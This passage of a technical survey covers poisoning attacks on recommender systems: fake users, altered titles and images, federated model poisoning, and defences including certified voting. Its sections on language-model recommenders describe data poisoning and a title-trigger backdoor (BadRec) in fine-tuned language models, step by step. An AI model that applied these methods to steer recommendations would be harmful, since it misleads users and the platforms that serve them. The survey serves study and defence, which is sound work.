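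The benefit was much smaller in two other tests. For unpopular targets on MovieLens-1M, SharpAP raised the hit ratio on BPR from 0.41% to 0.48%, or about four more people. On an Amazon book dataset with 52,643 users, about 526 fake accounts reached 13 additional people through BPR with SharpAP and 5 without it.

Xie and colleagues repeated the MovieLens experiment with LightGCN as the surrogate. SharpAP again improved the results on all five victims, but some of the figures may be unreliable. With SharpAP added to the unrolled attack, the hit ratios on weighted factorization and BPR match those from the first surrogate to every printed digit. The hit ratio for SimGCL without an attack is 1.52% in one experiment and 2.42% in the other, although the choice of surrogate can't affect it.

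### Data, queries and lost effect

| Attack | Genuine data needed | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Attack | None | 100,000 recommendation lists per dataset in the tests |
| RAPU | An incomplete or partly wrong copy of the victim's interactions | None |
| CopyAttack | Profiles from another platform | Lists for all pretend users after each copied profile |
| Agate and colleagues | Profiles from another platform | Some, to refine the policy after training on a surrogate |
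| SharpAP | All of the victim's interactions | None |

The attacks thus rely on either data or queries instead of knowledge of the victim model. SharpAP works without knowing the algorithm but still requires complete interaction records, which few services publish. Reverse Attack doesn't require these records, but its queries could alert an operator before the attack begins.

Tests by Xie and colleagues give an estimate of how much an attack loses by using the wrong surrogate. Without SharpAP, fake users fitted to LightGCN raised its hit ratio on MovieLens-1M by 1.15 percentage points, while those fitted to weighted factorization raised it by 0.74. When weighted factorization was the victim, the gain fell from 1.29 points with the matching surrogate to 0.89 with LightGCN as the surrogate. The wrong surrogate therefore reduced the effect by about a third. With SharpAP, fake users fitted to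 weighted factorization raised LightGCN's hit ratio by 2.25 points, more than those fitted to LightGCN itself did without SharpAP.

The cross-platform attacks are harder to place on this scale. Fan and colleagues consider white-box gradient methods inapplicable to their setting, and Agate and colleagues compare their attack only with random profiles and popular fillers.

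## Poisoning recommenders built on language models

Language models can make recommendations themselves, as well as write profiles for attackers and, as in LoRec, judge histories for a defender. To build such a recommender, the operator fine-tunes a language model, which means continuing an existing model's training on the service's own records, including those of the fake users.

### Where fake data enters training

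One design writes each history as text. In an example from Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, the prompt lists the items a user has clicked and asks which item from a pool of candidates the user will like next. The correct answer is the title of the item the user actually chose. Fine-tuning minimizes

$$L=-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j}\log p(y_j\mid X,\,y_{<j})$$

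where X is the prompt and the y_j are the tokens of the answer Y, which are words or parts of words. A fake user adds another prompt with the target's title as the answer. A seller can also influence training by rewriting a title, because the new wording then appears in every training example that mentions the product.

A generative recommender replaces titles with short item codes, also called semantic IDs. It reads a user's history as a string of codes and generates the next item's code one token at a time. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OneRec, which runs on major short-video platforms. Fake users add histories that end with the target item's code. The item's description matters only beforehand, when the operator computes the codes.

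*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks VIP5, a multimodal recommender that represents each item in a user's history by its text and by features that an image encoder extracts from its picture. Fine-tuning trains only small added layers and leaves the language model and the image encoder unchanged. Guan and colleagues assume that the training examples include users' reviews and photographs, so a fake user can contribute words and pictures as well as clicks.

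### Item codes and beam search

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the operator turns each product's text into an embedding and then into a code of three numbers. The method, residual quantization, finds the vector nearest to the embedding in a fixed list and records that vector's number. It then subtracts the vector from the embedding and repeats the search on the remainder with another list. The first number therefore gives the item's rough position, and the other two refine it. For example, two measuring instruments, a digital caliper (104-186-66) and a digital angle gauge (104-196-253), share their first number, while a metal clamp (193-239-110) has a different one.

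The recommender builds codes by beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial codes at each step. Suppose it keeps two, and the first number is 104 with probability 0.45, 107 with 0.35 and 193 with 0.20, so the search drops 193. If every code starting with 193 led to the clamp, the clamp would have a probability of 0.20. It could then be the most likely single item, since many items share the other 0.80, but the search would never reach it. A recommender that returns fifty items keeps at least fifty partial codes, so it misses likely items less often, but it still discards candidates after each number.

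An attacker therefore has to make the early numbers of the target's code likely. Each fake history that ends with the clamp trains the model to predict all three numbers, because the loss includes the probability of each one. The first number is probably the hardest to make likely, since it competes with the first numbers of other items the user might want. Genuine purchases of other items whose codes begin with 193 may help.

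### Promoting an item after a chosen trigger

AlignPoison uses conditional targeting, promoting the target only to users whose latest item is a chosen trigger. For example, the seller of the clamp might want it shown to anyone who has just bought the popular caliper. Zhang and colleagues argue that this captures valuable traffic and is harder to notice in overall statistics.

The attack changes only the training data. The attacker can add fake histories, see the whole catalogue, submit any history to the recommender and read the recommendations it returns. They have no access to the model, the item codes or genuine users' histories, and can't edit item descriptions.

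In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that fake histories promoted a target item far more when they included the trigger. They added 1% fake histories to Amazon data on industrial products. Histories of random items followed by the target raised the target's hit ratio on ten-item lists by 0.1 percentage points. With the trigger inserted just before the target, the increase was 43.3 points. Adding the trigger took the increase from 0 to 33.5 points on office products, and from 1.3 to 9.8 points on the short-video dataset MicroLens.

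This comparison favours the trigger because the test used only histories that end with it. The result also fits the earlier example of the mug bought right after a tent. Any model that predicts the next item could learn such a link, so the experiment doesn't show that item codes make a recommender easier to poison.

AlignPoison goes further by choosing the items that come before the trigger:

1. Query the recommender with items from the catalogue and count how often each item appears in the results.
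2. Use these results to form candidate prefixes, which are short histories of one or two items.
3. Query each prefix and keep it only if the trigger appears in the resulting list.
4. Score each remaining prefix Q.
5. Draw prefixes at random, favouring high scores, and complete each one with the trigger and the target.

The score and the probability of drawing a prefix are

$$U(Q)=\phi(r_Q)^{w_r}\,\text{pop}(Q)^{w_p},\qquad \pi(Q)\propto e^{U(Q)/\alpha}$$

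where r_Q is the trigger's rank after the prefix, φ is a function that is larger for better ranks, and pop(Q) is the estimated popularity of the prefix's items. The weights w_r and w_p set the influence of each factor. If two prefixes score 1.0 and 0.5, the better one gets 73% of the fake histories with α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, and 99% with α = 0.1.

The two factors estimate how often genuine users reach the trigger through that prefix, but not how much the fake histories will raise the target there. The attacker also never trains a model on the fake data, so AlignPoison doesn't solve the bilevel problem.

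### AlignPoison's results

The main victim used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small openly available language model, to generate the codes. Each target came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and was paired with its own trigger from the twenty most popular items. One percent of the 36,619 training examples for industrial products would be about 370 fake histories, shared among all the pairs. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the target's hit ratio on ten-item lists for histories that end with the trigger. Every attack placed the trigger and the target at the end of the fake histories, and the attacks differed only in the earlier items.

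| Items before the trigger | Industrial, 0.5% | Industrial, 1% | Office, 0.5% | Office, 1% | MicroLens, 0.5% | MicroLens, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.9 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Popular | 22.7 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Adapted from DDSP | 20.5 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| AlignPoison | 36.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

AlignPoison led in every column, but its advantage was negligible on office products with 1% fake histories, where random items did slightly better on lists of three and five. Some attacks weakened when the number of fake histories doubled. This may be chance, since the results include no measure of spread.

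Choosing prefixes by both parts of the score worked best. On office products with 0.5% fake histories, it raised the hit ratio on three-item lists by 16.6 points, compared with 11.2 for the trigger's rank alone. Popularity alone raised it by 4.8 points, less than the 10.0 from random prefixes.

AlignPoison needs few queries. On MicroLens, it achieved 22.5 points with 100 queries, a tiny fraction of the number *Reverse Attack* used, compared with 23.2 points for the full search. It also worked on a recommender built on Llama-3.2-1B, with an increase of 18.7 points, compared with 13.6 for random prefixes.

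Recommendations for histories without a trigger changed little on the two product datasets. But on MicroLens with 0.5% fake histories, the share of ten-item lists containing the user's actual next item fell by about a third, from about 6% to 4%. Zhang and colleagues report the targets' exposure only for histories that end with a trigger, so it is unclear how much the attack also promotes the targets for other histories.

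Zhang and colleagues ran two detection tests but did not study defences systematically. One detector spreads suspicion through the graph of users and items. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine users, it caught between 0 and 1.2% of fake ones, about what random flagging would achieve. They give no results from this detector for other attacks, so it may work poorly on these data regardless of the attack.

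The other test measured how unusual each history looked inside the recommender. It scored 0.64 to 0.71 for AlignPoison and 0.88 to 0.94 for popular fillers, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection. This test left out the target, which is the most suspicious part of a fake history. An operator could instead look for obscure items that suddenly start to follow one bestseller.

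### Changing text and images together

VENOMREC changes both the training data and item content through fake users, who add the target item to their histories and submit altered text and images for it. Guan and colleagues argue that changing only the text or only the image has little effect, because the unchanged one keeps the model's interpretation close to the original. If both change in the same direction, the model combines them into a consistent but false signal.

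The attacker can't see the victim's parameters but knows which public models it uses, such as the image encoder CLIP and the language model T5. With these as a stand-in, the attack works as follows:

1. Take bestsellers from the target's category, compute a joint text-and-image embedding for each, and average them. The average, z*, is the destination.
2. Use the stand-in's attention, which measures how strongly words and parts of the image influence one another, to find the most influential ones.
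3. Adjust the features of those image parts within a fixed limit, trying several directions and keeping the one that moves the target's embedding closest to z*.
4. Replace influential words if this also brings the embedding closer, but reject replacements that make the text fit the image noticeably worse.
5. Recompute the attention and repeat steps 2 to 4.

The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the target's embedding and z*. As in AlignPoison, the attacker doesn't simulate the victim's training.

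Step 3 changes image features, but a real attacker can change only the pixels of the photograph they upload. They would still have to make an image that produces the desired features.

The fake users made up 0.1% of users, or about 39 accounts on the clothing data, and the target item came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue. The table shows the percentage of test users whose twenty-item lists included the target item. VIP5 used either a small or a larger version of T5, and its prompts contained examples. The "text only" attack replaces influential words with synonyms.

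| Attack | Clothing, small | Clothing, larger | Sports, small | Sports, larger | Toys, small | Toys, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fake interactions | 13.3 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 6.2 | 95.4 |
| Text only | 2.1 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 27.3 | 12.2 | 91.8 |
| VENOMREC | 71.7 | 48.5 | 58.4 | 55.8 | 86.7 | 96.5 |

These shares may overstate the target's visibility on a real service, because the small model seems to have ranked only a short list of candidates. Without an attack, its twenty-item lists for clothing included 34% of users' actual next purchases, which would be very high if it had ranked the full catalogue of 23,033 products.

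Guan and colleagues also added the parts of the attack one at a time on the clothing data. Fake histories that combined the target with bestsellers, without altered content, reached 26.7% of users, twice as many as random fake interactions did. Altering the image raised this to 41.7%, and altering the text separately raised it to 56.2%. Coordinating the two changes raised it to 71.7%. The attack weakened quickly with more targets, reaching 29.0% with three and 13.0% with five.

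None of the three defences tested stopped the attack. An autoencoder for detecting unusual histories left the share at 71.7%, normalizing the text lowered it to 71.0%, and removing rare words lowered it to 68.2%. None of the defences checked the images or whether the text and images had shifted together.

### When the attacker doesn't know the prompt

A recommender that reads histories as text also depends on the operator's instructions, which outsiders normally can't see. PUDA, the prompt-unknown attack by Zhao and colleagues, tries to infer those instructions. It then adds fake histories to the training data and rewrites the target item's title.

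The attacker sees 20% of the genuine interactions and can query the victim recommender a limited number of times. GPT-4o is given interaction histories and the items that followed, and proposes instructions that could have led a recommender to predict those items. The attacker scores each instruction by the accuracy it gives a surrogate recommender, combines and rewords the strongest candidates, and keeps the best one when accuracy stops improving. The resulting instruction works well but may differ from the operator's. The surrogate also trains on slightly altered histories labelled with the victim's answers, so it learns the victim's behaviour more directly.

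GPT-4o then rewrites the target's title in the style of popular items and of items the surrogate recommends often. In one example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" becomes "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". The method is supposed to keep the word overlap between the old and new titles at 0.7 or more on these data, but these two titles share only 5 of 11 distinct words, or 0.45. This can happen because the method uses the best available title if it runs out of attempts.

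Each fake history starts with a popular item. The attacker then repeatedly adds the candidate item that makes the history most similar to the average genuine one. The candidates include the target items, but the published rule does not favor them, so it is unclear how strongly these histories promote the targets.

The victim used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the surrogate used one with 1 billion. With fake users equal to 2% of genuine ones, PUDA raised the hit ratio on ten-item lists from 0.0105% to 0.0405% on Amazon beauty products. Zhao and colleagues report this as about a 3.9-fold improvement, but it means that rewritten titles and about 805 fake accounts reached roughly 12 more people. On the book site Goodreads, no target appeared on any ten-item list. On fifty-item lists, the hit ratio rose from 0 to 0.0657%, the same result as an attack that only inserted punctuation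 into the titles.

The experiments don't include a defence. An operator could check whether a title changed shortly before new accounts began to interact with the product.

### Backdoors in item titles

A backdoor is a hidden response that the model learns in training and a particular input, the trigger, activates later. AlignPoison's trigger is an item in the user's history. BadRec, the attack by Ning and colleagues, uses text in an item's title as its trigger, so it changes both the training data and item content. They imagine an employee who plants the trigger "5v" and sells it to retailers, one of whom renames a product "Camera_5v".

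The attacker adds the trigger to the titles of several items and creates fake users with random or copied histories. In each fake training example, the correct answer is an item whose title contains the trigger. Since the histories have nothing in common, the model learns to choose such items regardless of the user's tastes. The attack involves no optimization against a model.

When 1% of the training examples were fake, the backdoor worked in 96 to 100% of tests on LLaRA, a recommender that combines item text with embeddings from an older recommender. It worked with triggers made of characters, words or whole sentences, and accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't fall. The attack also succeeded against TALLRec, which answers yes or no about a single item, when one of its 16 training examples (6%) was fake.

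These success rates apply only to items already among the candidates in the prompt. If another system selects those candidates from a large catalogue, the backdoor may not get the item selected. The percentages reported for two of the datasets are also consistent with test sets of only about 100 examples.

Ning and colleagues propose a defence called P-Scanner, a language model fine-tuned to recognize titles that contain a trigger. A second language model invents triggers for it to practise on and learns to produce more of those it misses. The operator then removes flagged items from the candidate pool. With a short trigger at the end of the title, the results in percent were as follows, where accuracy is the share of users whose next item the model predicted correctly when no trigger was present:

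| Defence | LastFM, attack success | LastFM, accuracy | MovieLens, attack success | MovieLens, accuracy | Steam, attack success | Steam, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 50.4 | 95.7 | 47.4 | 99.5 | 43.9 |
| Rewording every title | 4.5 | 30.1 | 2.3 | 27.1 | 5.4 | 33.4 |
| P-Scanner | 0 | 41.0 | 0 | 42.1 | 0 | 41.8 |

P-Scanner stopped the attack and preserved accuracy much better than rewording every title, though accuracy still fell by nine percentage points on LastFM. It looks for text that doesn't fit the rest of the title, so it might miss a fluent title like PUDA's. It also can't detect AlignPoison, which doesn't alter titles.

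### Content read at recommendation time

Language-model recommenders are also vulnerable to evasion attacks, which target a model already in use. Ning and colleagues cite CheatAgent, which alters the prompts and histories given to the recommender. Zhao and colleagues describe another that rewrites the target's description after training. An assistant that reads product pages or reviews before recommending anything can be manipulated the same way. These attacks need no fake users in the training data and work immediately, but only while the misleading content is in the model's input. Poisoning takes effect only after the next training run, but the effect remains even if the fake accounts are removed, until the operator retrains without their data.

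### Are these recommenders harder to poison with fake interactions?

Guan and colleagues' results don't consistently support their claim that fake interactions have limited influence on multimodal recommenders because these models rely on item content. On the toy data, random fake interactions from about 19 accounts reached 6.2% of users with the small version of T5 but 95.4% with the larger one.

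They also ran VENOMREC against DiffMM, an older type of multimodal recommender, using the same datasets and method of choosing targets. On ten-item lists, the attack reached 66.7% of DiffMM's users on the sports data, 36.6% on clothing and 71.4% on toys. VIP5 with the small language model was more robust in all three cases, at 17.5%, 26.0% and 62.3%. The attack also alters text and images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fake interactions.

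PUDA's weak results also suggest that recommenders built on language models are somewhat robust to poisoning. On Amazon beauty products, DDSP's hit ratio against SASRec was about a hundred times PUDA's, with half the share of fake users. The two experiments used different attacks and numbers of targets, so the type of recommender may explain only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues found that even without an attack, the model recommended some very unpopular items, which they attribute to the wording of the items' titles. If recommendations depend heavily on text, additional clicks should matter less.

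AlignPoison is evidence against general robustness, since fake histories alone had a large effect after a trigger. Running the same fake histories against SASRec would show whether a recommender that generates item codes is easier or harder to steer this way.

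## Malicious clients in federated recommenders

The recommenders described so far collect users' histories on a central server. A federated recommender leaves each history on the user's own phone or computer, called a client, and the clients train a shared model. This protects privacy, but it also lets a malicious client submit changes to the model's parameters instead of the ratings or clicks of an ordinary fake user.

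### How the clients train the model

In federated matrix factorization, the server stores the item embeddings, and each client stores its user's history and user embedding. Training repeats the following round:

1. The server picks a group of clients and sends them the current item embeddings.
2. Each client calculates how to change its user embedding and the item embeddings to fit the user's history better. For comparison, it also draws some random items that the user hasn't interacted with.
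3. The client updates the user embedding on the device and sends the server only the gradients for the items.
4. The server averages the gradients and updates the item embeddings.

With learning rate η and n clients, the last step changes the embedding of item j to

$$v_j\leftarrow v_j-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{c} g_{cj}$$

where g_cj is the gradient from client c. Clients train the shared layers of a neural recommender in the same way.

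In a federated recommender, the server sends the current item embeddings to every participating client, including the attacker's. By contrast, the attacker in *Reverse Attack* collected 100,000 recommendation lists just to approximate the items' positions in the embedding space. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) reports that people commonly consider federated recommenders fairly secure because an attacker can't see other users' histories or embeddings.

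A malicious client can also send gradients that no real history would produce. Rong and colleagues train their recommender on pairs of items, one that the user chose and one drawn at random. For such a pair, an honest client's gradient for the chosen item j is

$$g_j=-\sigma(s_k-s_j)\,u$$

where u is the user's embedding, s_j and s_k are the scores of the chosen and the random item, and σ is the logistic function. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the gradient is never longer than u. However, the server never sees u, so it can't check whether a gradient comes from a real user. Wang and colleagues call this kind of attack model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning.

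### One averaged update

In the earlier two-number example, the attacker wanted to move the target film from (0.1, −0.4) to (−0.3, 0.4), a change of (−0.4, 0.8). With a learning rate of 0.05, an honest client whose user is at (−0.5, 0.6) can contribute at most (−0.025, 0.03) from one pair, even before averaging.

Suppose that 3 of the 100 clients in a round are malicious and that no honest client sends a gradient for this obscure film. If the server divides by 100, each malicious client can send a gradient that amounts to a change of (−13.3, 26.7). The average is then (−0.4, 0.8), and the attack succeeds in one round. If the server divides only by the number of clients that sent a gradient for the film, each malicious client needs to send only (−0.4, 0.8).

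A popular film is harder to manipulate. If 60 honest clients also send gradients for it, the three malicious clients must each submit gradients for about 21 times the change they want, and the honest clients' gradients counteract that change in later rounds.

### Moving the target among popular items

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, use the fact that popular items end up close together in a trained recommender. Their attacker knows roughly how popular each item is, for example from sales figures on eBay or charts on Spotify. The attacker trains a small network, the popularity estimator, to predict an item's popularity level from its embedding. The malicious clients behave normally at first and then send gradients that minimize

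$$-\sum_{u}\log\hat y_{ut}\;-\;\alpha\log p_{\text{top}}(v_t)\;+\;\gamma\sum_u\|\tilde g_u-\bar g\|$$

where the sums run over the malicious clients. The first term raises the target's score for the attacker's own accounts. In the second, p_top is the estimator's probability that the target belongs to the most popular group, so this term moves the target's embedding towards those of popular items. The third keeps each false gradient g̃_u close to ḡ, the average gradient the malicious clients would have sent honestly.

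The victim was a neural collaborative filtering model, and the target was the least popular item. Malicious clients made up 10% of users on MovieLens-1M (about 604) and 5% on Amazon phone products (about 659). After 40 epochs of the attack, the target appeared on every user's five-item recommendation list.

With 20% malicious clients, PipAttack still reached every user without its popularity term, but more slowly. The term seems to matter more when the attacker has fewer clients. When Rong and colleagues tested a version with only the first term on MovieLens-1M, it reached no users with 10% malicious clients and all users with 20%. The full PipAttack reached 95% of users with 10% malicious clients.

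Zhang and colleagues report that recommendations stayed accurate under the attack, but Rong and colleagues found that with 10% malicious clients, the share of users whose held-out item appeared on their ten-item list fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. However, that share was between 43% and 45% for PipAttack and all three other gradient attacks in the comparison, whether malicious clients made up 10% or 40% of users, and even when an attack failed to promote the target at all. The drop is so uniform that it may come from a difference in the experimental set-up rather than from the attacks.

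### Estimating users from a few public interactions

FedRecAttack doesn't need popularity data. Rong and colleagues point out that some interactions, such as likes, follows and comments, are public even when clicks and purchases are private. In each round, the attacker holds the received item embeddings fixed and finds the user embeddings that best fit the public interactions. With these estimates, the attacker can calculate how to change the item embeddings to reduce

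$$\sum_u g\big(\min_{i\in\Gamma_u}\hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{ut}\big),\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge 0\\ e^x-1 & x<0\end{cases}$$

where Γ_u is the estimated recommendation list of user u, without any target items. The slope of g is 1 while the target scores below the last listed item and shrinks once the target overtakes it. If the target leads by 2, the slope is only 0.14. Rong and colleagues think this is why their attack hardly affects other recommendations.

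The attacker then divides the desired gradient among the malicious clients. Each client sends gradients for at most 60 items, about as many as a typical honest client sends, and each item's gradient has a norm of at most 1. The items include the targets and some fillers, which the attacker draws at random, favoring those that need large changes. The next client sends part of what remains of the desired gradient.

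In this approach, the attacker finds the best step for the current round and recalculates in the next. It doesn't solve the bilevel problem because it can't predict the honest clients' future gradients.

The attacker in the main tests saw 1% of each user's interactions. Rong and colleagues compared the attack with accounts that interact with the target and popular fillers and then train honestly. HR@10 in percent was:

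| Dataset | Popular fillers, 3% | FedRecAttack, 3% | Popular fillers, 5% | FedRecAttack, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.1 | 74.5 | 0.1 | 94.8 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.6 | 97.5 | 5.0 | 97.0 |
| Steam | 31.3 | 98.5 | 76.4 | 98.5 |

On the MovieLens datasets, nearly all the effect depended on sending false gradients. On the sparser Steam data, a simple rule for choosing the fake history was already enough to reach three quarters of users when 5% of clients (about 188) were malicious.

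The attack needs a minimum number of malicious clients to work. On MovieLens-100K, 19 malicious clients (2%) achieved a hit ratio below 1%, while 28 (3%) achieved about 74%. Below the threshold, honest clients that draw the target item as a random negative may cancel most of the malicious clients' effect.

The attack failed completely without public interactions, yet 1% of interactions is only about one per user on MovieLens-100K. One film is weak evidence of a person's taste, so the attacker probably benefits from a rough estimate of users' tastes as a group. Accuracy on MovieLens-1M fell only from 59.4% to 59.0% with 10% malicious clients.

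### Using only the item embeddings

In *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024) present PoisonFRS, an attack that uses fake users with no interaction histories and needs neither public interactions nor popularity data. They argue that registering fake users takes fewer resources than taking over genuine users' devices, because one device can impersonate several accounts.

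The attacker infers which items are popular from the embeddings. Most items are unpopular, so the average of all item embeddings should resemble an unpopular item, and popular items should be the ones least like it. The attack works as follows:

1. Average all item embeddings and calculate each item's dot product with the average.
2. Take the five items with the lowest results as the likely popular ones.
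3. Average their embeddings and multiply the result by ten. This is the target's destination.
4. In each later round, send the difference between the destination and the target's current embedding.

Multiplying the five items' average by ten to get the destination also multiplies each user's score by ten. If the average is (−0.6, 0.5), the score for a user at (−0.5, 0.6) rises from 0.6 to 6.0, far above that of any ordinary item. For a user at (0.5, −0.6), the score falls from −0.6 to −6.0. This may be why the attack never reached more than about 80% of users on Yelp.

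The fake users also send updates for 59 filler items. These updates are meant to move the items that have changed most back to their earlier positions. The published formula has the opposite sign, so it would push them further away, but the number of fillers hardly affected the results.

PoisonFRS promoted the least popular item. With 0.03% fake users, or about one account on Steam and four on Yelp, it put the item on 98% of five-item lists on Steam and 72% on Yelp. With the same share of fake users, FedRecAttack reached 19% of users on Yelp and none on Steam, and PipAttack failed on both. Ordinary data poisoning needed far more accounts. On Yelp, the bandwagon attack had no effect with 1% fake users but reached 62% of users with 10%, compared with 81% for PoisonFRS.

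Yin and colleagues don't report how accurate the other recommendations remained. Their comparison also omits A-hum, which *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (2024) describes as an earlier attack that works without knowledge of which items users interacted with.

### Clipping and robust averaging

A server can clip gradients by shortening any that exceed a set length. Clipping slows an attack but doesn't stop it if the attacker can take part in many rounds. FedRecAttack already keeps each gradient to a length of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a server that adds up the gradients, 47 clients can still move an item's embedding by 0.47 in each round they all join.

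Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median takes the middle value of each coordinate, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum uses only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. HiCS, a defence designed for federated recommenders, stores incoming updates, then clips and applies only their largest elements.

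Yin and colleagues tested PoisonFRS against all of these. With 0.03% fake users, HR@5 in percent was:

| Dataset | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Clipping | HiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Yelp | 72 | 71 | 72 | 71 | 69 | 70 |
| MovieLens-10M | 99 | 38 | 98 | 98 | 19 | 38 |
| MovieLens-20M | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The defences made a large difference only on MovieLens-10M, where 0.05% fake users, or about 35 accounts, were enough to restore the hit ratio to 99% or more. PipAttack also reached every user despite a trimmed-mean defence when 20% of clients were malicious.

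Robust averaging relies on an honest majority among the clients that update a particular item, rather than among all clients. Suppose three malicious clients each submit an increase of 0.8 to one coordinate of the target's embedding, and the only honest client updating that item submits a change of zero. The mean is 0.6. The median is 0.8, and so is the trimmed mean, because it drops the honest value along with one of the false ones. Krum also picks a malicious update, since the three are identical. With 60 honest clients instead of one, the median would be close to zero.

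If the server counted every missing update as a zero, the median would protect obscure items, but it would also keep their embeddings from being trained, because an embedding could move only if more than half of the clients in the round updated it. Rong and colleagues argue that these rules also suit recommenders poorly because users' embeddings differ widely, so honest gradients for the same item differ too, and false ones are harder to detect.

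Even so, the Steam result under median aggregation is surprising. Honest clients also update an obscure game when they draw it as a random negative. With about 30 games per user and one negative for each, about 20 of the 3,753 clients would update a given game if all took part in a round. One fake account shouldn't control the median of 21 updates, so the result suggests that far fewer clients updated the target at once.

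An operator could also inspect the item embeddings, which it stores. PoisonFRS makes the target's embedding about ten times as long as the average of the five popular items' embeddings. Without this scaling, the hit ratio on Yelp was low. Limiting the length of every item embedding would remove much of the advantage, but Yin and colleagues didn't test this defence. They base their claim that the server can't detect the attack on a two-dimensional plot in which genuine and false updates overlap.

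### Contrastive learning as a defence

In *Robust federated contrastive recommender system against targeted model poisoning attack*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) address two weaknesses of federated recommenders: malicious clients and the small amount of data on each device. The preprint, *Robust Federated Contrastive Recommender System against Model Poisoning Attack* (2024), proposes contrastive learning with altered copies of the embeddings, so that each client can learn more from its few interactions.

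Contrastive learning doesn't by itself protect a recommender from poisoning. In the graph recommenders that CLeaR attacked, it spread the embeddings more evenly and made unpopular items easier to promote. In a federated recommender, the same spreading would probably shorten the distance PipAttack has to move its target item. A robust form of contrastive learning therefore has to improve learning from sparse data without bringing unpopular items too close to popular ones.

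### Newer attacks and real deployments

Recent attacks are more selective about their victims or gradients. *Spattack* promotes an item to a chosen subgroup of users. Each malicious client builds a set of items relevant to that subgroup, uses it to estimate the members' embeddings, and calculates gradients that raise the promoted item's rank for them. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) describes HidAttack, which chooses its gradients during training using a bandit model, a method that learns from repeated trials which option works best.

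The experiments with PipAttack, FedRecAttack and PoisonFRS all simulate clients on public datasets. Yin and colleagues mention Amazon Personalize as a platform where fake users could operate without local data, but it is a cloud service that trains on records its customers upload, so its training isn't federated. On a working federated service, an attacker would also have to change the app's training code or imitate its messages to the server. These simulations assume the attacker can do this.

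## Guarantees against a bounded number of fake users

Researchers tested the defences described so far against particular attacks, so a new attack may get past them. A certificate is a proof that a bounded number of fake users can change recommendations by no more than a stated amount, whatever those users submit. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the first framework for building recommenders with such a proof.

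### What PORE guarantees

Let T(M, u) be the list of N items that the system recommends to genuine user u when it trains on the genuine ratings M. Let M′ be the same ratings with up to e fake users added. PORE computes a number r for each user such that

$$\min_{M'}\,\big|\,T(M,u)\cap T(M',u)\,\big|\;\ge\; r$$

If an attacker adds up to e fake users, at least r of the N items a user would have been recommended without the attack stay on that user's list, whatever ratings the fake users submit. This holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and every genuine rating, and each fake user rates the whole catalogue. The value of r differs between users and falls as e rises.

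The proof also works with any set of items in place of T(M, u). If the set contains films the user is known to like, r/N is a lower bound on the list's precision, the share of recommended items that the user likes.

### Voting over random subsets

PORE can use any recommendation algorithm as its base:

1. Draw s users at random, without replacement, and keep only their ratings.
2. Train a base recommender on this subset.
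3. Record the N′ items it recommends to each user in the subset. Users outside the subset get no recommendations from it.
4. Repeat for many subsets, and count how often each item is recommended to each user.
5. Recommend the N items with the highest counts.

Like robust averaging on a federated server, the vote limits what a minority can change. Fake users affect only the base recommenders whose subsets include them. With n genuine users, the share of subsets without any fake user is

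$$\binom{n}{s}\Big/\binom{n+e}{s}$$

For 1,000 genuine users, 10 fake users and subsets of 100, this equals 910/1010 × 909/1009 × … × 901/1001, or about 35%. The share falls quickly as subsets grow:

| Users per subset | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets without a fake user | 90% | 82% | 60% | 35% | 11% | 3% |

Each base recommender has less training data when the subsets are small. A film with 20 ratings has two on average in a subset of 100 users, and often none in a subset of 20. Each user also appears in fewer subsets, so the final list is based on fewer votes.

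### From clean subsets to a certificate

Adding fake users doesn't change the votes from subsets that contain only genuine users. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every other vote.

In the example with subsets of 100, a given user is in about 182 contaminated subsets for every 100 clean ones. Suppose each base recommender suggests one item, and three items get 33 clean votes each. To push one of them off a ten-item list, the attacker has to raise eight other items to 33 votes each, which takes about 264 votes. The attacker has only 182, so all three items stay.

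If four items have 25 clean votes each, the attacker can remove one of them by giving seven rivals 25 votes each, or 175 in total. If ten items have 10 clean votes each, the attacker can replace the whole list. But with subsets of 20, the attacker would have only 21 votes for every 100 clean ones, so eight of those ten items would be safe.

For one suggestion per base recommender, and leaving out rounding, PORE certifies r items if

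$$p_r>\frac{P_c+\sigma}{c}\quad\text{for some }c\le N-r+1,\qquad \sigma=\frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}$$

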